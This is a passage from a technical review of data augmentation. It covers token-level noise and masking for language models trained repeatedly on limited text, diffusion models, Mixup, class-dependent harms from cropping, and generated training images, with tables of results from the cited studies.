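Chen and colleagues' variance formula applies to a model of fixed size as the number of examples grows. Such a model usually cannot fit every example when the labels are noisy. Training without augmentation already minimises the loss on the original examples, so augmentation can raise that loss but not lower it. Their result for wide networks instead assumes that a classifier can separate all the altered copies with a positive margin, which lets training reach a low loss on them.

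Balestriero and colleagues' calculations for linear models do not depend on the training error. Rajput and colleagues require zero mistakes on both the original training examples and their augmented copies. This condition is the closest to Inception's result on CIFAR-10.

Bouyahia and colleagues bound only the difference between the loss on the altered copies and the expected loss on new data, so their bound allows any training error. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is good. If strong alterations raise the loss on the copies to 2, a gap of zero means that the expected loss on new data is also 2.

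## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Image classifiers usually train on the same images dozens or hundreds of times. Developers of large language models have mostly had enough text to use each document about once, so overfitting was a smaller concern. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of human writing. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, cite a projection that the supply of public text may run out by 2028. After that, more training will mean reusing text, and several recent studies test whether augmentation makes the repetition more useful.

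Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard training task is next-token prediction, in which the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions, averaged over tokens. Validation loss is this average on held-out text, which these studies use in place of test error. A loss of 4 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The loss on new text cannot reach zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

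An epoch is one pass through the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that text repeated for up to about four epochs is nearly as useful as new text, and that further repetition adds less and less. Eventually the validation loss starts to rise.

### Three ways to alter a text

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens of web text. Under a common rule of thumb, a model of that size should be trained on 40 times as much text. Without augmentation, validation loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the 100 epochs.

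The experiments tested three families of alteration. Without alteration, a model trained on the sentence "the cat sat on the mat" receives "the cat sat on the" and has to predict "cat sat on the mat", one token at a time.

- Token noise replaces some input tokens with a blank marker (masking) or with random tokens from the vocabulary. The input might become "the cat lamp on the", but the model still has to predict "cat sat on the mat".
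- Permutation changes the order. The model may predict the sentence from right to left, starting with "mat". In fill-in-the-middle, a middle part such as "sat on" moves to the end, so the model receives the words on both sides before predicting it.
- Offset prediction asks for a later token. After "the cat", the model might have to predict "on" instead of "sat".

Special tokens indicate which direction or offset applies. Only token noise keeps the original labels, as cropping an image does. The other two families change the task, so they are augmentation in a looser sense. Chen and colleagues turned off all three families when measuring validation loss.

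| Augmentation | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Masking, 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Random replacement, 5% | 3.912 | 20 |
| Random replacement, 15% | 3.841 | 28 |
| Random replacement, 30% | 3.865 | 44 |
| Right to left, half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, half of the sequences | 3.947 | 16 |
| Offsets 1 to 5, equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
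| Offsets 1 to 5, mostly 1 | 3.870 | 60 |
| 15% replacement and offsets (mostly 1) | 3.995 | 44 |
| 5% replacement, right to left and offsets (mostly 1) | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination raised the typical probability of the correct token from 1.8% to 2.2%. The advantage remained after a final phase of training with a falling learning rate, which brought the loss to 3.792 with the combination and 4.000 without it.

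Chen and colleagues suggest that random replacement beats masking because the model has to infer from context which tokens are wrong, whereas a blank marker shows which they are. Offsets helped only when the next token was still the usual target, and in the better version it was the target about 64% of the time. Combining offsets with 15% replacement lost nearly all the benefit of either, presumably because replacement corrupted the nearby words needed to predict further ahead. Reducing replacement to 5% and adding right-to-left prediction gave the best result.

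Fill-in-the-middle's lowest loss was 0.068 below the baseline's, about a third of the best combination's gain, although the paper concludes that the method gives no benefit. That conclusion seems to rest on later epochs, since the fill-in-the-middle model also started to get worse after epoch 16 and was worse than the unaugmented one by epoch 40. Stopping at epoch 16 would still have given a better model. The table has only one figure per setting, though, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

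The best combination raised average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 41.0% to 42.9%. Most of the increase came from one test, where the baseline scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the augmented model scored 58%.

### Separating memorisation from other sources of loss

Validation losses alone do not show why augmentation helps. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, investigated this with artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. They generated the text from a 1,024-symbol Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before it.

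The lowest average loss that any model can achieve on new text from such a source is its entropy rate, H. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that symbol j follows symbol i, and πᵢ is how often symbol i occurs, then

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ

H is zero if every symbol has only one possible successor. If all 1,024 symbols are equally likely to come next, H is ln 1,024, or 6.93.

Shin and Kim split the validation loss at the end of training into four parts:

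L_final = H + (L_abund − H) + (L_min − L_abund) + (L_final − L_min)

L_abund is the loss the same model reaches with plenty of text, here 140 million tokens. L_min is its lowest validation loss with only 2 million tokens. The first bracket is the approximation term, the loss above H that remains even with abundant data. The second is the estimation term, the extra loss from having little data. The third is the memorisation term, the rise in loss after the lowest point.

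They trained models for about 65 epochs, with and without replacing 15% of the input tokens at random.

| Source | Replacement | Approximation | Estimation | Memorisation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable (H = 1.65) | no | 0.040 | 0.102 | 2.29 | 4.1 |
| Predictable (H = 1.65) | yes | 0.081 | 0.177 | 2.41 | 4.3 |
| Intermediate (H = 5.02) | no | 0.066 | 0.212 | 4.78 | 10.1 |
| Intermediate (H = 5.02) | yes | 0.120 | 0.157 | 2.02 | 7.3 |
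| Nearly random (H = 6.81) | no | 0.072 | 0.057 | 5.39 | 12.3 |
| Nearly random (H = 6.81) | yes | 0.095 | 0.033 | 2.05 | 9.0 |

On the two less predictable sources, replacement cut the memorisation term by 58% and 62%. The changes in the other two terms cancelled out, so the lowest loss stayed the same and replacement helped only after the loss had reached its minimum. On the predictable source, replacement raised all three terms.

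Replacement improved these heavily overtrained models, but not enough to make them useful. Every final loss in the last four rows is worse than 6.93, the loss a model would have if it gave all the symbols equal probability.

### Lower validation loss with more verbatim memorisation

Shin and Kim also measured the loss on clean training text rather than the corrupted copies used in training. To test for verbatim memorisation, they gave the model at least 1,024 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

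| Source | Replacement | Loss on clean training text | Loss on held-out text | Passages reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | no | 0.14 | 4.06 | 69% |
| Predictable | yes | 0.04 | 4.40 | 90% |
| Intermediate | no | 0.30 | 10.02 | 55% |
| Intermediate | yes | 0.30 | 7.32 | 79% |
| Nearly random | no | 0.83 | 12.47 | 40% |
| Nearly random | yes | 0.70 | 9.48 | 56% |

All the training losses are far below H, which is possible only if the models memorised their training sequences. On the intermediate source, replacement left the training loss unchanged and lowered the held-out loss by 2.70. This parallels Inception's result on CIFAR-10, and the claim holds under both readings. On the nearly random source, the training loss fell slightly, so the claim holds only under the weaker reading. The lower training loss is unlikely to have caused the improvement in held-out loss, because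 training loss also fell on the predictable source, where held-out loss got worse.

Replacement increased verbatim memorisation on all three sources. These models memorised their training data despite augmentation, as did the networks that fitted random image labels. Memorisation may have increased because a model trained on corrupted text learns to recognise a passage from many tokens at once, and can continue correctly after a mistake. The "memorisation term" measures the rise in held-out loss that accompanies memorisation, not the amount of text memorised, so its name can mislead.

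### Why predictable text benefits least

Shin and Kim explain the cost of replacement as shrinkage, which pulls the model's predictions towards the overall frequencies of the tokens. Suppose all the symbols in a Markov chain are equally common and 15% of the inputs are random. A symbol that the model receives is then genuine about 85% of the time, and the best prediction is

Q = 0.85 P + 0.15 π

where P is the true distribution of the next symbol and π is the overall distribution. If the next symbol is certain, the model gives it a probability of about 85% instead of 100%, and the loss on clean text rises from 0 to 0.16. If the next symbol has nothing to do with the current one, P equals π and replacement costs nothing. The effect resembles the penalty that Bishop derived for noisy inputs.

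The harm from replacement does not depend on memorisation. With abundant data, where reducing overfitting could not help, replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05.

Replacing tokens with random ones usually does less harm on real text, because the model can often identify the replacements. On Korean web text, a third of the random tokens never occurred in the training text. Such a token works much like a blank marker, so the model discounts the genuine ones less.

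### The benefit depends on when training stops

The drawback is present from the start, but the benefit appears only once the model begins to overfit. Shin and Kim showed this on Korean web text by training a model with 336 million weights on 7.4 million tokens, again replacing 15% of the inputs.

| Length of training | Where they measured the loss | Reduction in validation loss from replacement |
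|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | lowest point | −0.06 |
| 4 epochs | lowest point | −0.02 |
| 6 epochs | lowest point | 0.11 |
| 8 epochs | lowest point | 0.17 |
| 22 epochs | lowest point | 0.06 |
| 22 epochs | end | 0.93 |

The learning rate fell gradually in the four shorter runs and stayed constant in the 22-epoch runs. In those longer runs, the loss rose from 4.91 to 7.38 without replacement and from 4.85 to 6.45 with replacement.

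The gain of 0.93 matters only to someone who trains for 22 epochs and keeps the final model. Most developers would stop earlier or keep the best version, so the fairest comparison trains each method for its own best length of time. In that comparison, replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 on average (0.05, 0.15 and 0.29 in three pairs of runs). The same comparison on Japanese web text gave a smaller but steadier gain of 0.08.

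The best amount of noise also depends on when training stops. Replacing half of the Korean tokens reduced the loss after 22 epochs by 1.85, twice as much as replacing 15%. But it raised the lowest loss reached during training by 0.10, whereas replacing 10% lowered it by 0.09.

### The census corpus

Replacement lowered the final loss on nine of ten real collections of text, although the difference was within the noise on two collections of SQL, a database language. On the tenth, a set of census records stored as text with the same fields in every record, replacement raised both the lowest loss and the final loss by 0.06.

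The shrinkage account suggests that this is because the records are highly predictable, so relying less on the context does a lot of harm and there is little overfitting to prevent. Without replacement, the loss rose only from 0.26 to 0.42 over all of training.

Predictability does not clearly separate the census records from other collections. A set of road accident records had an even lower minimum loss, 0.17, yet replacement helped slightly. Adjacent tokens were about equally informative about each other in the census records, the accident records and a collection of system logs. Shin and Kim's formula for the harm from shrinkage gives about 0.004 for the census records, a fifteenth of the harm observed, and similar values for the other two.

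Gzip compression was the only measure that set the census records apart. They shrank to 4.9% of their original size, compared with 6.3% for the logs and 6.8% for the accident records. Only one collection was harmed, which is not enough to establish a threshold, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Masking on top of strong weight decay

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested augmentation against a stronger baseline. Following earlier work by Kim and colleagues, they retuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs for every model size. With 100 million tokens of text, the best weight decay was between 0.4 and 3.2, far above the usual 0.1.

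They then added a second loss on a masked copy of each text:

L_total = L(x) + 0.4 L(x̃)

Here L is the next-token loss, x is the original text and x̃ is a copy with up to half of its tokens masked. For a model with 257 million weights, the usual weight decay gave a validation loss of 3.88, the retuned settings gave 3.42, and adding masking lowered this to 3.40. Retuning therefore lowered the loss over 20 times as much as masking did. Hernández-García and König found the opposite order for image classifiers, but they had not retuned weight decay.

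Masking gave a small gain, about 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million weights) and 0.03 for the largest (1.4 billion). It helped in all five matched pairs of runs at each size. It also helped on computer code, for which Xu and colleagues had not tuned the settings.

Like Geiping and colleagues with images, they converted the gain into an equivalent amount of extra data. With 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, but with 100 million the ratio was only 1.06. These ratios come from curves extrapolated to infinitely large models, and they depend on the formula used for the curves. At 300 million tokens, four formulas gave ratios from 1.17 to 1.55.

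The largest model scored 55.3% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, up from the baseline's 45.1%. This is weak evidence of better comprehension because the baseline was below the 50% expected from guessing.

Xu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model in which each training passage contains two kinds of clue. The first, such as a rare name, identifies the passage and lets the language model recall what comes next. The second is a general pattern that also appears in new text. A large enough language model can fit the training set using only the first kind, so it may learn almost nothing from the second. Masking sometimes hides the name but leaves the pattern visible, so the language model has to learn the pattern. It need not forget the name, so this explanation is compatible with the extra verbatim memorisation that Shin and Kim found.

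These results suggest that part of Chen and colleagues' gain could disappear with a better baseline, since their weight decay was only 0.033. Some of the gain would probably remain, because replacement still removed 46% of the rise in loss on Korean web text when Shin and Kim raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5. In addition, Xu and colleagues tested only masking, which was weaker than replacement in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

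### Do diffusion language models benefit from hidden augmentation?

A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly masked tokens from the words on both sides. It generates text by starting with every token masked and filling them in over several steps, whereas the usual autoregressive models write from left to right. A diffusion model trains on a newly masked version of each passage at every epoch, and even a ten-token passage has 1,024 possible versions.

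Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models tolerate repetition much better than autoregressive models. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a validation loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50. They attribute this to "implicit data augmentation", particularly to learning to predict tokens in many orders. In their tests, masking the inputs of an autoregressive model did not help, but training one on 16 token orders brought it close to the diffusion model.

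Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree about how much masking contributes. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, they found that masking 10% of the inputs improved an autoregressive model, but it still performed much worse than diffusion models. They attribute the rest of the advantage to flexible ordering and greater computation, since diffusion models needed over 100 times as much computation to reach their best results. They also found that diffusion models eventually overfit.

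Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, attribute nearly all of diffusion models' advantage to masking. When they masked a random share of the tokens in each passage, from none to all, but kept the autoregressive task, average accuracy on six tests was 48.0%, compared with 48.1% for diffusion and 46.8% for an ordinary autoregressive model. Without any masking, however, raising weight decay to 0.5 gave 50.0%, and 10% dropout in some of the layers gave 51.3%.

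The conflicting results on masking may come from differences in how the studies masked tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues blocked the model's access to the chosen tokens instead of inserting a marker. Ni and colleagues masked a fixed share, and the model failed when that share was high. Gao and colleagues varied the share, which left many passages lightly masked and may be why heavy masking did less harm.

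Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of the reported advantage came from weak baselines:

| Model with 257 million weights | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column does not prove that the autoregressive model is better. *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion models remain stable without weight decay, while autoregressive models usually generalise worse without it. This fits the view that masking acts as a built-in regulariser, although the table shows that diffusion models still gain from weight decay and that an autoregressive model can largely make up for the lack of masking.

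### Validation loss and small models

Validation loss can rise while a model's answers improve. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model with a billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, but on multiple-choice questions the gap between its losses on the right and wrong answers kept widening. They suggest that the model had become overconfident, so that each confident mistake added a lot to the loss. Replacement pulls predictions towards the overall frequencies, so some of Shin and Kim's large gains at the end of training may come from lower confidence rather than a better model of the language.

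The models in the 2026 experiments are also tiny by current standards. Chen and colleagues tested only one size, and Shin and Kim's larger model had about 45 weights for every token of Korean text. It is unclear how the results would change with scale. Shin and Kim found that replacement lowered the minimum loss on Korean web text by 0.15 in a model with 134 million weights but by only 0.06 in one with 336 million. With masking, Xu and colleagues found that larger models gained more. However, they retuned weight decay for each size, whereas Shin and Kim kept it fixed, so the two trends are not directly comparable. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion weights or 400 million tokens of distinct text.

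## Cases where training error rises or test error does not fall

Augmentation does not always lower test error, and it can raise training error even when it does. It raised Inception V3's training error on ImageNet while lowering its test error, whereas random token replacement raised the loss on new text for the census records. A rise in training error is common and often harmless, but when test error rises, the altered examples often no longer match their labels.

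### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use two scores: Diversity, which is the final training loss on augmented data, and Affinity, which measures how far the altered images depart from the originals for a particular model. To find Affinity, they train the model without the augmentation, then subtract its accuracy on the original validation images from its accuracy on altered copies. If the model gets 90% of the originals right and 75% of the altered copies, the augmentation has an Affinity of −15 percentage points.

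Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither Affinity nor Diversity alone predicted test accuracy. Cutout, for example, had an Affinity below −15 points on CIFAR-10, yet it raised test accuracy more than two points above the unaugmented network's 89.7%. The two scores were much more informative together. Among augmentations with similar values of one score, those with a higher value of the other generally gave higher accuracy.

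A high training loss on altered copies is therefore often a good sign, but it may mean either that the copies are so varied that the network takes longer to fit them or that they have lost the information that determines the label. Suppose an alteration blanks out the whole picture a tenth of the time, and there are ten equally common classes. The best possible loss on a blank picture is ln 10, or 2.30, so the average augmented loss cannot fall below 0.23. The blanks raise Diversity but give the network no information about the classes. They also lower Affinity, by about 8 points for a model with 90% accuracy, so Affinity is needed alongside Diversity to detect the lost information.

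Computing diversity requires training the network to the end, and by then one could measure test accuracy instead. *DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different measure, the variance of a model's predicted probabilities across altered copies of the same image. This measure resembles the variance penalty in Dao and colleagues' theory, and it correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy. But it ignores the labels, so a rotation that turned a 6 into a 9 would count as very diverse.

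The effect of an augmentation also depends on how it is applied. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues augmented the training set only once, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than none, and the few gains were within the margin of error. Turning every training image upside down cut test accuracy by almost 50%. Turning the images upside down for only the first third of training, then switching to the originals, gave higher accuracy than using the originals throughout.

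### Mixup and the floor under its training loss

Mixup changes what a training loss of zero would mean. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of the random-label experiments, blend two random training examples and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixup draws λ, the first image's share of the blend, from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A small α leaves most images almost unblended, and a large α makes most blends nearly even.

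If a label is 70% cat and 30% dog, the lowest possible cross-entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. When α = 1, the minimum averaged over all values of λ is ½ for two images of different classes and zero for two of the same class. With C equally common classes, the Mixup loss therefore cannot fall below (C − 1)/(2C), as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*. This bound is 0.45 for ten classes and 0.495 for the 100 classes in He and colleagues' experiment, which is just over a third of the Mixup loss of 1.356 that they measured.

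Mixup, which trains a model on blends of examples and their labels, can prevent it from fitting the original examples, because different blends may produce the same input with different labels. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with examples of one class at 0 and 2 and an example of the other class at 1. An even blend of the examples at 0 and 2 produces an input of 1 with the wrong label. If such blends are common enough, a smooth model will misclassify the original example at 1. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives a dataset on which minimising the Mixup loss fails to minimise the original loss. It also proves that, under mild conditions on the data, a sufficiently flexible classifier minimises both.

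A less flexible model may have to fit the original data less closely in order to fit the augmented data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the example of a logistic model with one input, where a quarter of the labels are positive at x = −1 and three quarters at x = 1. Ordinary training matches these frequencies exactly, but Mixup with α = 1 produces a slightly flatter curve. Working the example through gives a predicted probability of about 74.8% at x = 1 instead of 75%, so the loss on the original training data rises very slightly.

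Mixup raised training error far more when Zhang, Cisse and colleagues randomised some of the labels in CIFAR-10. They trained a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs with strong blending (α of 8 or 32) and measured training error separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images.

| Labels randomised | Method | Training error, correct labels | Training error, random labels | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
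| 20% | Ordinary | 0.05% | 0.28% | 16.6% |
| 20% | Mixup | 2.27% | 86.32% | 6.4% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 0.26% | 0.64% | 44.6% |
| 50% | Mixup | 5.84% | 85.71% | 12.7% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 0.62% | 0.83% | 73.9% |
| 80% | Mixup | 18.92% | 85.44% | 30.9% |

With 20% of the labels randomised, total training error rose from about 0.1% to 19%, while test error fell by more than half. Most of the extra training errors were failures to memorise random labels, and fitting those labels would not have helped on new images. This result clearly contradicts the stronger reading but is consistent with the weaker one.

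Longer training can reverse the benefit of Mixup even when the original labels are correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs with Mixup and no other augmentation. After about 200 epochs, test accuracy began to fall while the loss on the blended images kept falling. Test accuracy did not fall this way without Mixup. When they added crops and flips and trained on only a tenth of the images, test accuracy still fell with Mixup, but the decline started much later.

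They attribute the decline to errors in the blended labels. If the true rule is y = x², an even blend of x = −1 and x = 1 has the input 0 and the label 1, but the correct label is 0. They show that, for a model with fixed features and squared error, early training moves the weights mainly towards the true rule and later training moves them towards a solution that also fits these errors. They concede that a regression model may not fully explain what happens in classification.

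### Finishing on less altered images

He et al. tested whether a poorer fit to the original images harms performance. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with strong augmentation, then for 50 more with only crops and flips.

| Strong augmentation | Loss on original images, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.098 → 0.0024 | 78.95% → 80.85% |
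| CutMix | 0.014 → 0.0008 | 79.75% → 80.46% |
| AutoAugment | 0.0009 → 0.0008 | 79.33% → 80.09% |

The Mixup network had the most room to fit the originals better, and it gained the most. So part of Mixup's effect on training error was harmful, though its other benefits outweighed the harm. Extra training probably does not explain most of the gain, because a network trained with crops and flips gained only 0.27 points from a similar final phase without augmentation. A better fit cannot fully explain it either, since AutoAugment's loss on the originals hardly changed. Ending training on images that resemble the test images may help in itself.

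An augmentation can also lower test error on one task and raise it on another. On ImageNet, Mixup and AutoAugment both improved a ResNet-50's classification accuracy. He et al. used these networks as the starting point for an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. The detector scored 72.0 when it started from the baseline network, 70.5 with AutoAugment and 67.4 with Mixup. After the final phase of training on less altered images, the scores for the two augmented networks rose to 73.1 and 73.3. He et al. suggest that strong augmentation had led the networks to ignore location, which matters little for classification.

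### Classes that lose accuracy

Data augmentation can raise average test accuracy while greatly lowering accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different strengths of random cropping, from keeping the whole image to allowing crops as small as 8% of it, with 20 networks at each strength. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the "barn spider" class from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

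They tested each of the 1,000 classes for a loss of accuracy and found losses in 45 at the 95% confidence level and in 26 at the 99% level. The stricter result is more convincing, because 1,000 tests could produce up to 50 false alarms on average at the 95% level but only up to 10 at the 99% level.

The harm varied with the architecture. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, cropping failed the 95% test in only 0.1% of classes. The harm was also not limited to augmentation, since weight decay failed the same test in 30.3% of classes for ResNet-50.

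*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the apparent harm to ImageNet's labels. Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects or fits two class names. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and stronger cropping made networks favour the second name for pictures of either. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that accept every reasonable answer. For the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under the official labels, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy.

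Some of the harm is real, however. With the more generous labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the official ones. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a loss of 4 points is two images, and some of these cases may be chance. Cropping is a plausible cause of others. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", which teaches the network to call wheels cars. Among the confusions affecting the worst-hit classes, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, 16% involved nearly identical classes, and 10% involved unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

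This explains why the classes that lost accuracy continued to lose it when Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun stopped cropping them. If "wheel" loses accuracy because of cropped cars, the car images should be cropped less. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduced cropping for the 50 classes that networks increasingly predicted by mistake.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
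|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (down to 8% of the image) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild (down to 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| Strong, but none for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Strong, but milder for wrongly predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Their remedy recovered almost half of the accuracy the affected classes had lost, but lowered average accuracy by 0.11 points. They chose the crop strengths using the same images they measured accuracy on, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new images.

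### Training images from a generator

Data augmentation can add images produced by a generative model instead of altered copies of real ones. If the generator learned from other data, any gain may come from that data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, ruled this out by training every generator only on the classifier's own training set.

Kua and Song tested four generators: a variational autoencoder, which produced blurry images, and three models that gradually turn random noise into an image (a diffusion model, a score-based model and flow matching). They trained ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-V2 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T, as classifiers on six datasets, two of them medical. For comparison, they added the same number of ordinary altered copies, made once before training. All the CIFAR runs, including those on real images only, already used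 random crops and flips.

These are some of the test accuracies with one added image for every real one:

| Network and dataset | Real images only | Autoencoder | Diffusion | Score-based | Flow matching | Ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85% | 93.38% | 94.51% | 94.44% | 94.31% | 95.11% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 85.44% | 85.50% | 88.82% | 89.09% | 88.74% | 87.60% |
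| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.66% | 72.62% | 75.93% | 75.85% | 74.92% | 76.85% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, CIFAR-100 | 41.92% | 42.48% | 47.32% | 51.43% | 49.60% | 46.55% |

Generated images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy in every case shown, while three of the four generators clearly helped the weaker networks. With eight generated images for every real one, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by more than 24 points to 66.41%. But Kua and Song fixed the number of passes over the training set, so this network also received about nine times as many weight updates as the one trained only on real images. Ordinary copies, which add the same number of updates, produced most of the improvement in the cases with the largest gains. With one added image per real one, copies gave about half to three quarters of the best generator's gain for the three weaker networks on the CIFAR datasets.

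Kua and Song also derive an upper bound on a classifier's excess risk, the gap between its expected error and the lowest error possible for that type of classifier. The bound grows with the distance between the real and generated images and with the share of generated images, and it shrinks as the training set gets larger. It also includes the training error on the real and generated images combined, and terms for how strongly the classifier and the generator depend on individual training examples.

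The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Kua and Song estimate a lower bound on it from the largest gap between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images. On CIFAR-10 this bound was 0.77 for the autoencoder and 0.03 for the score-based model. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger bound tended to help less.

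The bound is too loose to predict the size of a gain, or even whether there will be one. Doubling CIFAR-10's 45,000 training images lowers the sample-size term by only about 0.002 at 95% confidence, ignoring constants. Adding images from the score-based model raises the distance term by at least 0.03. Leaving aside the unmeasured terms, the bound gets worse, yet ViT's accuracy rose by 3.65 points.

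### Conditions for a lower test error

A network needs enough capacity and training time to learn from the altered examples. On spoken commands, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that Mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the test error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%. On ImageNet, Mixup lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.2 points after 90 passes through the training data and by 1.5 points after 200. Very strong blending made networks underfit. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training for far longer with Mixup made test accuracy fall.

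Extra capacity does not help if the augmentation makes the labels wrong. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove that a model with zero training error on mislabelled copies must differ from the true rule, because it has fitted the wrong labels exactly. Pretrained networks could recognise some ImageNet classes from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to drop when about half was missing. Strong cropping still raised average accuracy, so an augmentation can help despite producing some wrong labels if most of its copies are labelled correctly.

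Augmentation also helps little when a classifier has little room to improve. Kua and Song point out that no augmentation can lower a classifier's error by more than its excess risk. When they trained ResNet-18 on only 9,000 CIFAR-100 images, ordinary copies raised its accuracy by 4.49 percentage points and score-based images raised it by 4.32. With all 45,000 images, ordinary copies raised accuracy by 0.19 points and score-based images lowered it by 0.81. Geiping and colleagues similarly found that augmentation loses value on large datasets. Augmentation can also lower the accuracy of a classifier that has room to improve. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, ViT classified only 77.64% of the test images correctly, and adding eight diffusion images for every real one reduced that to 72.62%.
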